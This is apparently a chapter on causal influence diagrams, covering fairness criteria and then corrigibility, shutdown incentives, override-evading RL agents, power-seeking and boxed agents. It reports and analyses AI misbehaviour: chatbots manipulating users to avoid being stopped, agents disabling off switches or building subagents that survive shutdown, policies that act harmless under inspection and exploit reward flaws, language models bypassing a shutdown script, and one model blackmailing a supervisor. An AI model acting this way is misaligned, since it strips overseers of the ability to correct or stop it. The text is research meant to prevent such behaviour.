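*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) argues that fairness should be a property of the objective. Its main example is an employer that wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours she works. Parental leave reduces her hours. The employer cannot observe future leave when hiring, but may be able to guess it from the applicant's age and gender.

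Future leave has no causal effect on the application, so every hiring policy based on the application is counterfactually fair with respect to leave. This includes a policy that rejects people because they seem likely to become parents. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this a failure of the definition, and argue that the employer's objective is incompatible with European Union law.

Their alternative begins with a choice of essential features, which would be legitimate to use even if they were strongly correlated with the sensitive attribute. An objective has value-of-information fairness if an agent that knew the essential features would gain nothing from also learning the attribute. Here, the essential feature is the quality of work. An employer that knew it might still benefit from knowing who will take leave, so the objective is unfair.

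To test this on a diagram, the modeller replaces the decision's actual observations with the essential features and checks whether the attribute is d-separated from the utility given those features. If it is, the objective is fair; otherwise, its fairness depends on the model's numerical values.

The employer can repair the objective by adjusting for leave. Jørgensen and colleagues multiply the quality of work by the employee's hours minus the average hours of people with the same leave status. (Taken literally, this gives no credit for good work to anyone with average hours. Adding the overall average back would solve that problem.)

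#### Where the two definitions disagree

A fair objective can require a policy to use the sensitive attribute. Suppose a college wants to admit able students, but teachers' grades equal ability plus a bias that depends on the student's group. The objective is fair because it depends only on ability, the essential feature. The best policy subtracts the group's bias from each grade, which requires knowing the group.

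In this simple model, the corrected policy is also counterfactually fair, since it recovers each student's ability exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues then add random noise to the grades, with separate noise terms for the grade a student would get as a member of each group. The terms may be correlated, but neither determines the other. A student could now have received almost any grade had she belonged to the other group. A 2022 result by Nilforoshan and colleagues implies that a counterfactually fair policy must then ignore grades. Subtracting the bias is still optimal and seems much more reasonable than admitting students at random.

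*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) reformulates counterfactual fairness in a way that may avoid this problem. It redraws noise in the counterfactual world, such as a distracting neighbour who affects whether a pupil finishes her homework. Under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness then requires only that people with the same value of a latent variable, such as ability, receive the same distribution of predictions in every group. Any predictor that depends only on that variable is therefore counterfactually fair. But the method has to recover the variable from a person's features and group, so it does not help when those leave the pupil's ability uncertain.

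#### How much depends on the essential features

For the grade predictor, whether the objective is fair depends on which features count as essential. If the school is essential, knowing race does not improve the prediction and the objective is fair. If nothing is essential, knowing race raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.65 and the objective is unfair. Deciding whether the school is essential raises the same question as deciding whether the path through the school is fair, so value-of-information fairness still requires a moral judgement.

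Jørgensen and colleagues find the same problem in a simulation of 100,000 applicants to a mathematics department that admits half of them. Maximising the number of graduates is a fair objective if graduation is the essential feature, but not if the test score is. They treat the test score as essential and make the objective fair by adding an adjustment for group membership. With this adjustment, the department has 97 fewer graduates in total, out of about 25,700, but 394 more from the minority group.

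They also apply the method to records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The only feature they treat as essential is whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony. Race improved predictions based on the charge alone, so they penalised high predicted risks for African-American defendants just enough to remove this improvement. The average predicted risk for these defendants fell from 0.56 to 0.44, close to the 0.43 for white defendants. The mean squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for a constant prediction. If they had also treated the number of prior offences as essential, race might have added less information and a smaller penalty might have been enough.

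A fair objective does not guarantee a fair decision. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, an employer needs physically strong workers but knows only the length of each applicant's hair. Strength is essential to the job and the objective is fair, but the optimal policy guesses strength from hair length, which correlates with sex. They therefore regard their criterion as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, and suggest collecting better data in such cases. They know of no intuitively fair policy that their criterion forbids, though this rests largely on their intuitions about their own examples.

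### Whether race can be a cause

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness both depend on what would happen if a person's race were different, and critics doubt that this question has a clear meaning. Nobody can assign an applicant a race the way an experimenter assigns a drug, and it is unclear what else about her life should change with her race.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman et al., 2025) describes two conclusions that people have drawn. One is that worse treatment is caused by something other than race, such as how others perceive a person's race. The other, more radical conclusion is that causal models of racial discrimination are misguided because they require modularity, meaning that it must be possible to change what determines one variable without disturbing how the others work. If attending certain schools is part of what it means to belong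 to a race in a particular society, then race and school are not separate variables, and no intervention could change one without the other.

Replacing race with perceived race works well when a person makes the decision. For instance, an experimenter can change the name on a job application and see whether the employer responds differently. This replacement does not help with the grade predictor, which does not take race as an input and depends on it only through the school.

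Mossé and colleagues defend race as a cause by treating it as a high-level summary of more specific features that someone could in principle change. The modeller must state which features make up race, and this lets her check modularity. For the grade predictor, she would have to decide whether the type of school is one of those features. If it is, the arrow from race to school is a mistake, and a predictor that uses the school is already using part of race. Otherwise, the arrow can stay and the earlier analysis applies. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether a claim of discrimination should compare people with different socially constructed attributes or compare the social norms that construct them.

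Another reply is to use definitions that do not require anyone's race to change. Jørgensen and colleagues see this as an advantage of value-of-information fairness, which depends only on whether knowing the attribute would improve decisions. Introduced total variation also needs only statistical relationships. The objection therefore applies to the theorem about response incentives and the analysis of separate paths, but not to every use of these diagrams in fairness research.

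A modeller who accepts race as a cause must still establish what it affects. *Causal Humility* (2026) applies three methods for inferring causal graphs to a widely used dataset on adults' incomes. The methods do not agree on any fully directed path from race, sex, age or marital status to income, so the paper classifies the fairness question as unresolved. An auditor should not take this as evidence of fairness, because failing to establish an arrow from data is not a reason to leave it out of the diagram.

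## Testing whether an agent accepts correction and shutdown

An AI system should change what it does when it is told to stop. Most researchers call being able to redirect a system "corrigibility", and Soares and colleagues proposed four requirements for it in 2015. A corrigible system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

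### A test in two parts

Everitt and colleagues suggest that a system should perhaps have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button, and they treat manipulation of a human overseer as an example of an instrumental control incentive. Combining these ideas gives a test for any diagram that contains an instruction:

1. There should be a response incentive on the instruction, so that every optimal policy takes it into account.
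2. There should be no instrumental control incentive on the instruction, so that the system has nothing to gain by influencing which instruction it receives.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give the example of a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the user is less likely to ask it to stop. If she does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

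```
                   (Values) --------------------------------------------.
                       |                                                |
                       v                                                v
[Manipulate] ----> (Request) - - > [Continue] ----> (Running) ----> <Utility>
```

In the diagram, the utility is the user's own. If the utility is conversation time instead, it depends only on whether the chatbot is running, so there is no arrow from the user's values. The request then gives the chatbot no useful information, so pruning removes the information link. There is no response incentive on the request, and never stopping is optimal.

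An engineer might respond by wiring the request directly to the off switch. The chatbot can no longer disobey, but the diagram now has a path from manipulation through the request to conversation time. Suppose only 20 per cent of users want to continue, and manipulation makes every user request the opposite of what she wants. Manipulation then raises the share of conversations that continue from 20 to 80 per cent. Forcing a system to obey can therefore give it an incentive to interfere with its instructions.

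Carey and Everitt evaluate the chatbot's behaviour by the user's utility. In their model, half of users want to continue and half want to stop. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who wants it and −1 to one who doesn't, while stopping is worth 0. Manipulating a user again reverses their request.

| Policy | User wants to stop | User wants to continue | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | Asks to stop; chatbot stops (0) | Asks to continue; chatbot continues (1) | 1/2 |
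| Manipulate, obey | Asks to continue; chatbot continues (−1) | Asks to stop; chatbot stops (0) | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | Asks to continue; chatbot stops (0) | Asks to stop; chatbot continues (1) | 1/2 |

The maximum expected utility is 1/2, so a chatbot that maximised the user's utility could follow either the first or the third policy. The third gives users what they want but removes their control, because asking the chatbot to stop makes it continue.

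The example also shows that the two-part test is only a first check. A chatbot that always does the opposite of what it is told still responds to the request, so a response incentive does not guarantee obedience. The second part of the test can count good behaviour against a system. Suppose the chatbot obeys without manipulating the user, but the request is set to what it would have been if the chatbot had manipulated the user. The expected utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2, so the request has an instrumental control incentive under this policy too, although all the chatbot does is leave the request accurate. To tell these cases apart, we need conditions on the system's behaviour and on the person giving the instructions.

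### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a model with two decisions by the agent. The first can influence a person's request, and the second can respond to it. Whether the system actually shuts down is a separate variable, because the first decision might have created other agents that keep running. Shutdown means that these subagents stop too. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

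- Obedience: if someone intervenes to make the request "shut down", the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect shutdown to be better than what the agent will otherwise do. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the system down is at least 0, where 0 is a level that the person considers neutral.

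Vigilance depends on the user as well as the agent, so a policy can be shutdown instructable with one user but not with another. A user who always requests shutdown is vigilant even if she knows very little, but more information lets her stay vigilant with fewer requests.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is not negative. To prove this, consider any information she might have when deciding what to request. If she is certain to request shutdown, obedience ensures that the system shuts down, so her expected utility is the same as under shutdown. If there is some chance that she won't request it, vigilance implies that the agent's policy is at least as good for her as shutdown. Averaging over everything she might know gives

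```
E[utility]  >=  E[utility if the system shuts down]  >=  0
```

where the second inequality is caution.

Caution rules out agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over an electricity network so that turning the agent off would give its user a utility of −10, and then runs the network badly, which gives her −2. A vigilant user need not request shutdown, because −2 is better than −10. She therefore ends up below 0 even if the agent is perfectly obedient.

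The guarantee does not rule out some kinds of manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the overall effect is good, a vigilant person has no reason to stop the agent. They also note that their conditions concern behaviour, whereas Soares and colleagues ruled out *attempts* to manipulate or deceive, and identifying attempts would require a definition of intent. Behaviour is easier to test because doing so requires neither access to the system's internals nor the assumption that the system maximises utility.

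### Keeping control when the person changes her mind

Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if, after specified changes in a person's values and behaviour, it would be at least as good for that person as shutting the system down. These changes matter because a user whose chatbot does the opposite of what she asks may not notice a problem until her values change. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed non-obstruction as a reason to want corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

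Carey and Everitt's theorem partly confirms this suggestion. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if it doesn't make the person stop requesting shutdown when she needs to.

One direction of the proof reuses the earlier argument. A change in the person's values doesn't affect whether the agent would obey a request, and the theorem considers only changes that leave her vigilant, so the policy remains at least as good as shutdown. For the other direction, if the agent would disobey in some situation, however rare, one can construct a person who requests shutdown in that situation and loses so much from disobedience that she would have been better off shutting the agent down at the start. A similar construction works for any lapse in vigilance. This is why the definitions require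 probability 1, and why obedience must extend to requests the person never makes.

For instance, suppose the chatbot's user comes to care only about being able to stop it, and loses 1 whenever it continues after she has asked it to stop. The chatbot that manipulates her and does the opposite of what she asks now gives her an expected utility of −1/2. She gets 0 from shutdown, and also from the chatbot that obeys without manipulating her.

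The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance matters because a user who has always liked her chatbot may have stopped paying attention to it. If she would now be better off without it but doesn't notice, obedience won't help her. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution, so the agent that runs the electricity network badly can still be non-obstructive.

#### Shutting down without instructions

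Because constant supervision is often impractical, Carey and Everitt define a weaker property, shutdown alignment, under which the agent shuts down whenever the person should expect shutdown to be better, whether or not she requests it. A cautious, shutdown-aligned policy also guarantees non-negative expected utility. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown-aligned, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the chatbot that does the opposite of what the user says is shutdown-aligned, since it stops exactly when she wants it to, but it isn't shutdown-instructable.

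Uncertainty about whether shutdown would be better can lead a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent to obey shutdown requests. Suppose the agent can reliably bring about its own shutdown but does not always do so. Suppose also that whenever the person requests shutdown or fails to be vigilant, the agent's observations leave open the possibility that shutdown would be better. The agent must then ensure that the person is vigilant and obey every shutdown request that actually occurs, which Carey and Everitt call weak shutdown instructability. This result does not apply to the chatbot, because it can account for how it distorted the request and work out what the user really wants.

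### Making the agent indifferent to the instruction

Utility indifference, the oldest of the methods that Carey and Everitt compare, gives the agent a compensatory reward when it receives a shutdown instruction. For example, if an agent expects a reward of 10 for continuing and 0 for shutting down, it receives an extra 10 when someone tells it to shut down. Changing the probability of the instruction then does not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

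The disadvantage is that the agent makes its first decision as though the shutdown instruction will never come. Suppose it can build a helper that raises its reward from 10 to 11 but would keep running after a shutdown. The agent builds the helper, because doing so gives it more reward if nobody requests shutdown. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to maintain equipment that it uses only during shutdown.

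Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is designed to prevent this. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

```
E[normal reward | do(no shutdown request)]
      +  E[shutdown reward | do(shutdown request)]
```

This is a path-specific objective, because intervening on the request leaves out the agent's influence on it. But the agent must still prepare for both instructions. If the penalty for failing to shut down is 100, building the helper gives a total of 11 − 100 = −89, compared with 10 for not building it, so the agent doesn't build it.

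Both methods produce good behaviour only under further conditions. Utility indifference yields weak shutdown instructability if four conditions hold:

- acting as though no shutdown will happen keeps the person vigilant;
- the agent can still obey afterwards;
- both instructions remain possible under every policy;
- shutting down is never harmful under any policy.

Causal indifference makes an agent fully shutdown instructable if some obedient policy exists and if the policies that maximise the causal indifference objective are cautious and keep the person vigilant.

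In both cases, the condition about vigilance assumes much of what a designer would want to prove. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the condition fails. Manipulation earns the agent some extra reward, and a manipulated person may fail to request shutdown when she needs it. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her, although neither gains anything from the change in her request. Her expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than her utility from shutdown. Removing the instrumental control incentive on the request does not remove the impact incentive, because manipulation can still change the request as a side effect. An indifferent agent also has no reason to correct a person's mistake.

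Carey and Everitt group Koen Holtman's 2020 proposal, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, with utility indifference. They do not analyse it separately, so their example with the manipulated person does not show whether Holtman's design would fail in the same way. A designer would need to check whether the agent keeps people informed, prepares for a change of utility function and avoids building subagents that would ignore the change.

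### Making the agent uncertain about its goal

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has to infer what a person values, so the person's instructions are useful evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in the off-switch game, where an agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the agent believes that its proposed action is worth 1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and that she knows which is true. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.2, and switching itself off gives 0. If the agent waits for her decision, she allows the action only if it is good, so the expected utility is 0.6. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch working.

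This result depends on how reliable the person is compared with the agent's confidence. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the agent thinks the action is good with probability p, then waiting is worth p − e and acting immediately is worth 2p − 1, so waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. With p at 0.6, the agent waits for anyone who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. With p at 0.95, it overrides a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Overriding her is in her interest if the agent's confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a mistaken prior, the agent ignores her in the cases where she needs to correct it.

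*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves did, that an agent's willingness to defer also depends on which other sources of information it has. If it can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and only then decide whether to act.

Carey and Everitt show that the agent can also misinterpret a person's instructions. In their example, an operator wants one of three options, numbered 0 to 2. The agent believes manipulation makes her report the next number, with 2 wrapping round to 0. Its optimal policy is to manipulate her and then subtract one from the number she reports, with 0 wrapping round to 2. If manipulation has no effect on her reports, subtracting one makes the agent choose the wrong option every time. She can't fix this by repeating her instruction, since the agent will keep subtracting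 one.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is provably shutdown-aligned under strong assumptions. The person must never request shutdown unnecessarily, and the agent must be able to control its own shutdown. The agent must also know the person's values from its observations and know everything else she bases her request on, but an agent that already knows her values has little need of her instructions.

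| Method | What it secures | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No incentive to influence the shutdown request | Builds subagents that ignore shutdown; neglects shutdown equipment; may manipulate as a side effect |
| Causal indifference | The same, plus preparation for either instruction | May manipulate as a side effect; has no incentive to inform the person |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | An incentive to learn from instructions | May override an unreliable person; a mistaken prior can make it ignore or misread her |
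| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability, if any policy can achieve it | Needs a way to measure vigilance and caution, which depend on the person's true utility |

Constrained optimisation is Carey and Everitt's own proposal. It maximises reward over only the policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution, so its guarantee follows directly from the definitions. They acknowledge that applying it exactly would require knowing the person's utility function, and that a designer who knew this function could maximise it instead. In practice, a designer would have to use approximations. For example, AI advisers could keep the person informed by debating the merits of a plan, and a penalty for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution.

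Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Switching off the computer is enough for a simple program, but might be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has passed its work to other agents.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent's actions

Sometimes a supervisor doesn't need the agent's cooperation because she can replace its actions directly, as when a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car. But the agent may still learn unwanted behaviour from being overridden. In an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled an automatic filter on its actions.

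*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses this situation with a modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a rule that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the current state and the agent's policy. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before deciding whether to intervene.

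A response incentive is undesirable in this setting. The supervisor's rule takes effect whether or not the agent responds to it, so the agent can only use its response to get around the rule. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of doing this. The agent can steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It can also shape its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene, for example by looking harmless when she inspects it.

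#### Four learning algorithms

Whether an agent learns these strategies depends on its training algorithm. Q-learning and two versions of an algorithm called Sarsa all estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what comes next. They differ in the next action they assume:

- Q-learning assumes the action with the highest estimated value.
- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy.
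- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed, including any override.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the values that would be correct without a supervisor, provided they try every action in every state infinitely often. A policy based on these values ignores the supervisor's overrides. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for future overrides but ignores a possible override of its current action. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those that earn more reward, adapt to overrides in every way that increases reward.

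They tested the algorithms on a task that an agent can perform in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, she forces the agent to abort, and it loses 3. Ten per cent of the time, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from these numbers.

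| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Attempted behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and was always honest would earn 1.8. The evolved policy earns more by behaving well when the supervisor tests it and exploiting the flaw in the reward function when its actions count. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn the least, but Langlois and Everitt say these algorithms are arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

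A second experiment used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other grid world, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, which was the worse choice, while the other two avoided it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore interference with their actions, whether it comes from a supervisor or from damage the agent does to itself.

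A designer can sometimes treat the two cases differently. If the program records the action the agent chose, rather than the random one it carried out, the effects of whisky become part of the environment, and Q-learning can learn to avoid them. This does not work for overrides that depend on the policy as a whole.

These experiments also disproved an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who designed the original grid worlds. They had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, but Virtual Sarsa does this and still ignores overrides.

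The theorems apply to algorithms that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible in large environments. Overrides can also prevent an agent from ever trying some actions, and then the convergence result does not apply. *The Veto Variable* similarly notes that the guarantee in Orseau and Armstrong's earlier work on safe interruptibility holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of learning.

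### Formal work since 2024

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem shows how little it takes to give an agent a reason to interfere with a shutdown button. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These options change only the probability that someone presses it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably try to cause one.

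For example, suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. The probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The expected utilities are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent chooses prevention. Utility indifference removes the incentive to prevent a press by adding 6 to the agent's utility after a press, which makes all three options worth 10.

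Thorstad highlights the assumption that tampering with the button does not matter in itself to the agent, which some natural responses to the theorem reject. If interfering lowered the agent's utility by 3, prevention would yield only 6.4 and the agent would leave the button alone. Thorstad also suggests distinguishing unconditional preferences from conditional ones. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked.

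Thorstad objects more broadly to using such results as evidence of existential risk. The argument depends on agents resisting shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would hinder many of the goals an agent might have. An agent that values human welfare among other things may have good reason to accept shutdown then. The usefulness of self-preservation is therefore not enough to show that an agent would resist, although an agent that misjudged the consequences still could. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, so developers need to know how serious the problem is before accepting that loss.

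*The Veto Variable* reaches its own conclusion by assuming that human override is bad for an agent, whatever the agent's goal. It acknowledges that override can benefit an agent that is uncertain about its goal, as in the off-switch game.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game, beginning with a one-round version in which the assistant and the person may have incomplete information. The assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for the person's decision, or shut down. The switch counts as functional if waiting and then receiving an "off" response would turn the assistant off. The requirement that any new agents the assistant creates also be corrigible appears only in the paper's multi-step version. Carey and Everitt's model handles this requirement by counting the system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped.

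### Shutdown experiments with language models

Language models can follow instructions in words, so researchers can test their response to shutdown directly. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 leading models mathematics problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told them that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

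The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. The researchers then added increasingly strong instructions to allow the shutdown. Thorstad reports these results:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

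In the original version, the models were told to solve problems and warned about a shutdown, but they were not told to allow it. Bypassing the script may therefore show persistence with the task more than disobedience. The second version is a better test of obedience, and in that version GPT-5 and o3 almost always complied. Grok 4 usually did not, even after the researchers made clear that shutdown should take priority over the task.

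Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, favour unclear instructions as the explanation for the resistance. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting completely once the strengthened instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. Resistance also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. If they had been trying to preserve themselves, this reason should have made them resist more.

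Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence for dangerous resistance because it involved one task with no serious consequences, clearer instructions reduced the resistance, and most of the resistance came from one model. The last point holds only for the versions with an explicit instruction. Without one, all three of the most capable models usually resisted. A failure rate of 2 per cent also falls short of obedience as Carey and Everitt define it, and an operator in an emergency may not have time to explain how and why a system should stop. All three models date from 2025, so their rates may not apply to newer systems.

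A causal influence diagram of the task has a path from bypassing the script, through the shutdown, to the number of problems solved. A model whose objective includes solving problems can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown. But the same diagram describes every model in the study, so it cannot explain why Grok 4 resisted so much more than GPT-5 after the same instruction. That difference depends on how training shaped each model's response to conflicting instructions.

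The mathematics task tests whether a model obeys, not whether it would influence the person who decides to shut it down. Lynch and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this when they gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. If he had given in, he would never have told the model to stop, so even a system that obeyed every instruction would have stayed on.

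## Testing whether an agent gains from influence outside its task

A model that blackmails its supervisor to avoid shutdown is using influence outside its task. An agent may also seek money, computing power or people's cooperation before anyone tries to stop it, because these would help it earn more reward later. How much it gains from doing so depends on how far into the future its objective extends.

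Suppose a program earns 1 for each day's work, but can instead use its first day to acquire a second computer that doubles its output from then on. Over 100 days, it earns 198 if it acquires the computer and 100 if it doesn't. Over a single day, it earns 0 if it acquires the computer and 1 if it doesn't. These totals don't depend on the kind of work, which is why Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the extreme case, in which an agent that took over the world would also control the process that rewards it and could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life.

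### No path through the outside world

To test for ambition, the modeller adds a node for the world outside the task and marks only the rewards the agent maximises as utilities. If no directed path runs from the decision through that node to any of those utilities, the agent cannot gain from influencing the outside world, according to the criterion for instrumental control incentives.

Here is a simplified diagram of an agent that works in a closed room for two episodes, which are separately scored periods of work. The outside world can change only between episodes, as a result of what happened in the room.

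```
[Actions 1] ----> (Room 1) ----> <Reward 1>
                     |
                     v
              (Outside world)
                     |
                     v
(Actions 2) ----> (Room 2) ----> (Reward 2)
```

The agent's first actions affect the outside world, which affects the second reward. But the second reward is not a utility for an agent that maximises only the reward of its current episode, so the diagram admits no incentive to influence the outside world. If the agent maximises the sum of both rewards, the second reward is also a utility, and a path leads from the first actions through the outside world to that utility.

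Suppose the agent can gain an outside advantage that costs 1 now and pays 10 in the next episode.

| Objective | Value of seeking the advantage | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both rewards | −1 + 10 = 9 | Seek it |
| Reward of the current episode | −1 | Decline it |
| Current reward plus 5 per cent of the next | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | Decline it |

The last objective gives the right answer here only because the advantage is small. If the advantage yielded a reward of 100, it would be worth −1 + 5, or 4, and the agent would seek it. Discounting future reward therefore weakens the incentive to seek the advantage, but the path remains unless future reward is excluded completely. Even then, if gaining the advantage didn't reduce reward within the episode, an agent with the episode-limited objective would be indifferent, and some optimal policies would take it.

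### The agent in the sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), around this cut-off. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode and assigns a reward of 0 to every remaining step before the door opens. The agent's rewards for that episode are therefore fixed before its actions can affect the outside world.

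The diagram does not rule out side effects. The outside world and the reward are both downstream of the agent's actions, so the diagram admits an impact incentive on the outside world, in Carey's sense. For example, the operator might leave with a plan for a bridge that is convincing but wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to be right only as far as the operator can recognise a right answer. They do not consider deception dangerous, because people can discover the faults and ask better questions in later episodes. This seems too relaxed, since an operator could act on a faulty plan before anyone discovers the fault.

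Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can affect that world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. But they also accept that the agent could use him without his knowledge, in which case he might not know what to avoid doing.

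#### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI does not know in advance how its surroundings work. It gives each possible model of the world a prior weight, updates the weights as it gains experience, and plans each episode using the single most probable model. To learn safely, it sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses its actions. The chance of this is

```
probability of asking the mentor  =  min(1, η × expected information gain)
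```

where η is a positive constant and the information gain measures how much the episode would change the agent's beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy.

The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squares of the mentor's probabilities of acting in each episode have a finite expected sum. For example, the result permits a probability of 1/i in episode i, which would have the mentor act in about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and 10 of the first 10,000. They also prove that the agent's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

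#### When the agent learns the wrong diagram

The agent plans with its learned model, which may not match the diagram of the room. In that model, the reward could be the number the operator types or the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both versions fit the agent's experience perfectly.

In the second model, a path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the reward, so an agent that believed this model could look for a way to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with "nice" properties does not guarantee that the agent will behave well.

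The remedy is a penalty on memory. Each world model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that stores information in the cells of a tape. While predicting what happens during an episode, it can use only a fixed number of cells, and raising that limit by one cell multiplies the model's prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory without penalty. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can put off computing outside events until then. A model that ties the current reward to outside events must keep track of them during the episode, which should take more cells.

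*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extended the penalty to the machine's internal states. Doubling the number of states gives a machine as much storage as one extra cell, so without this change a model could avoid the penalty by using more states.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if the reward in it corresponds to something real that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. Their theorem is

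```
P(from some episode on, every model the agent plans with is benign)  →  1   as  β → 0
```

The proof combines three claims. The model that the agent plans with eventually makes accurate predictions about the agent's behaviour and its results. If the penalty is severe enough, this model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. The third claim is an assumption: Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. A model that was not benign would therefore be either too inaccurate or too large for the agent to keep using.

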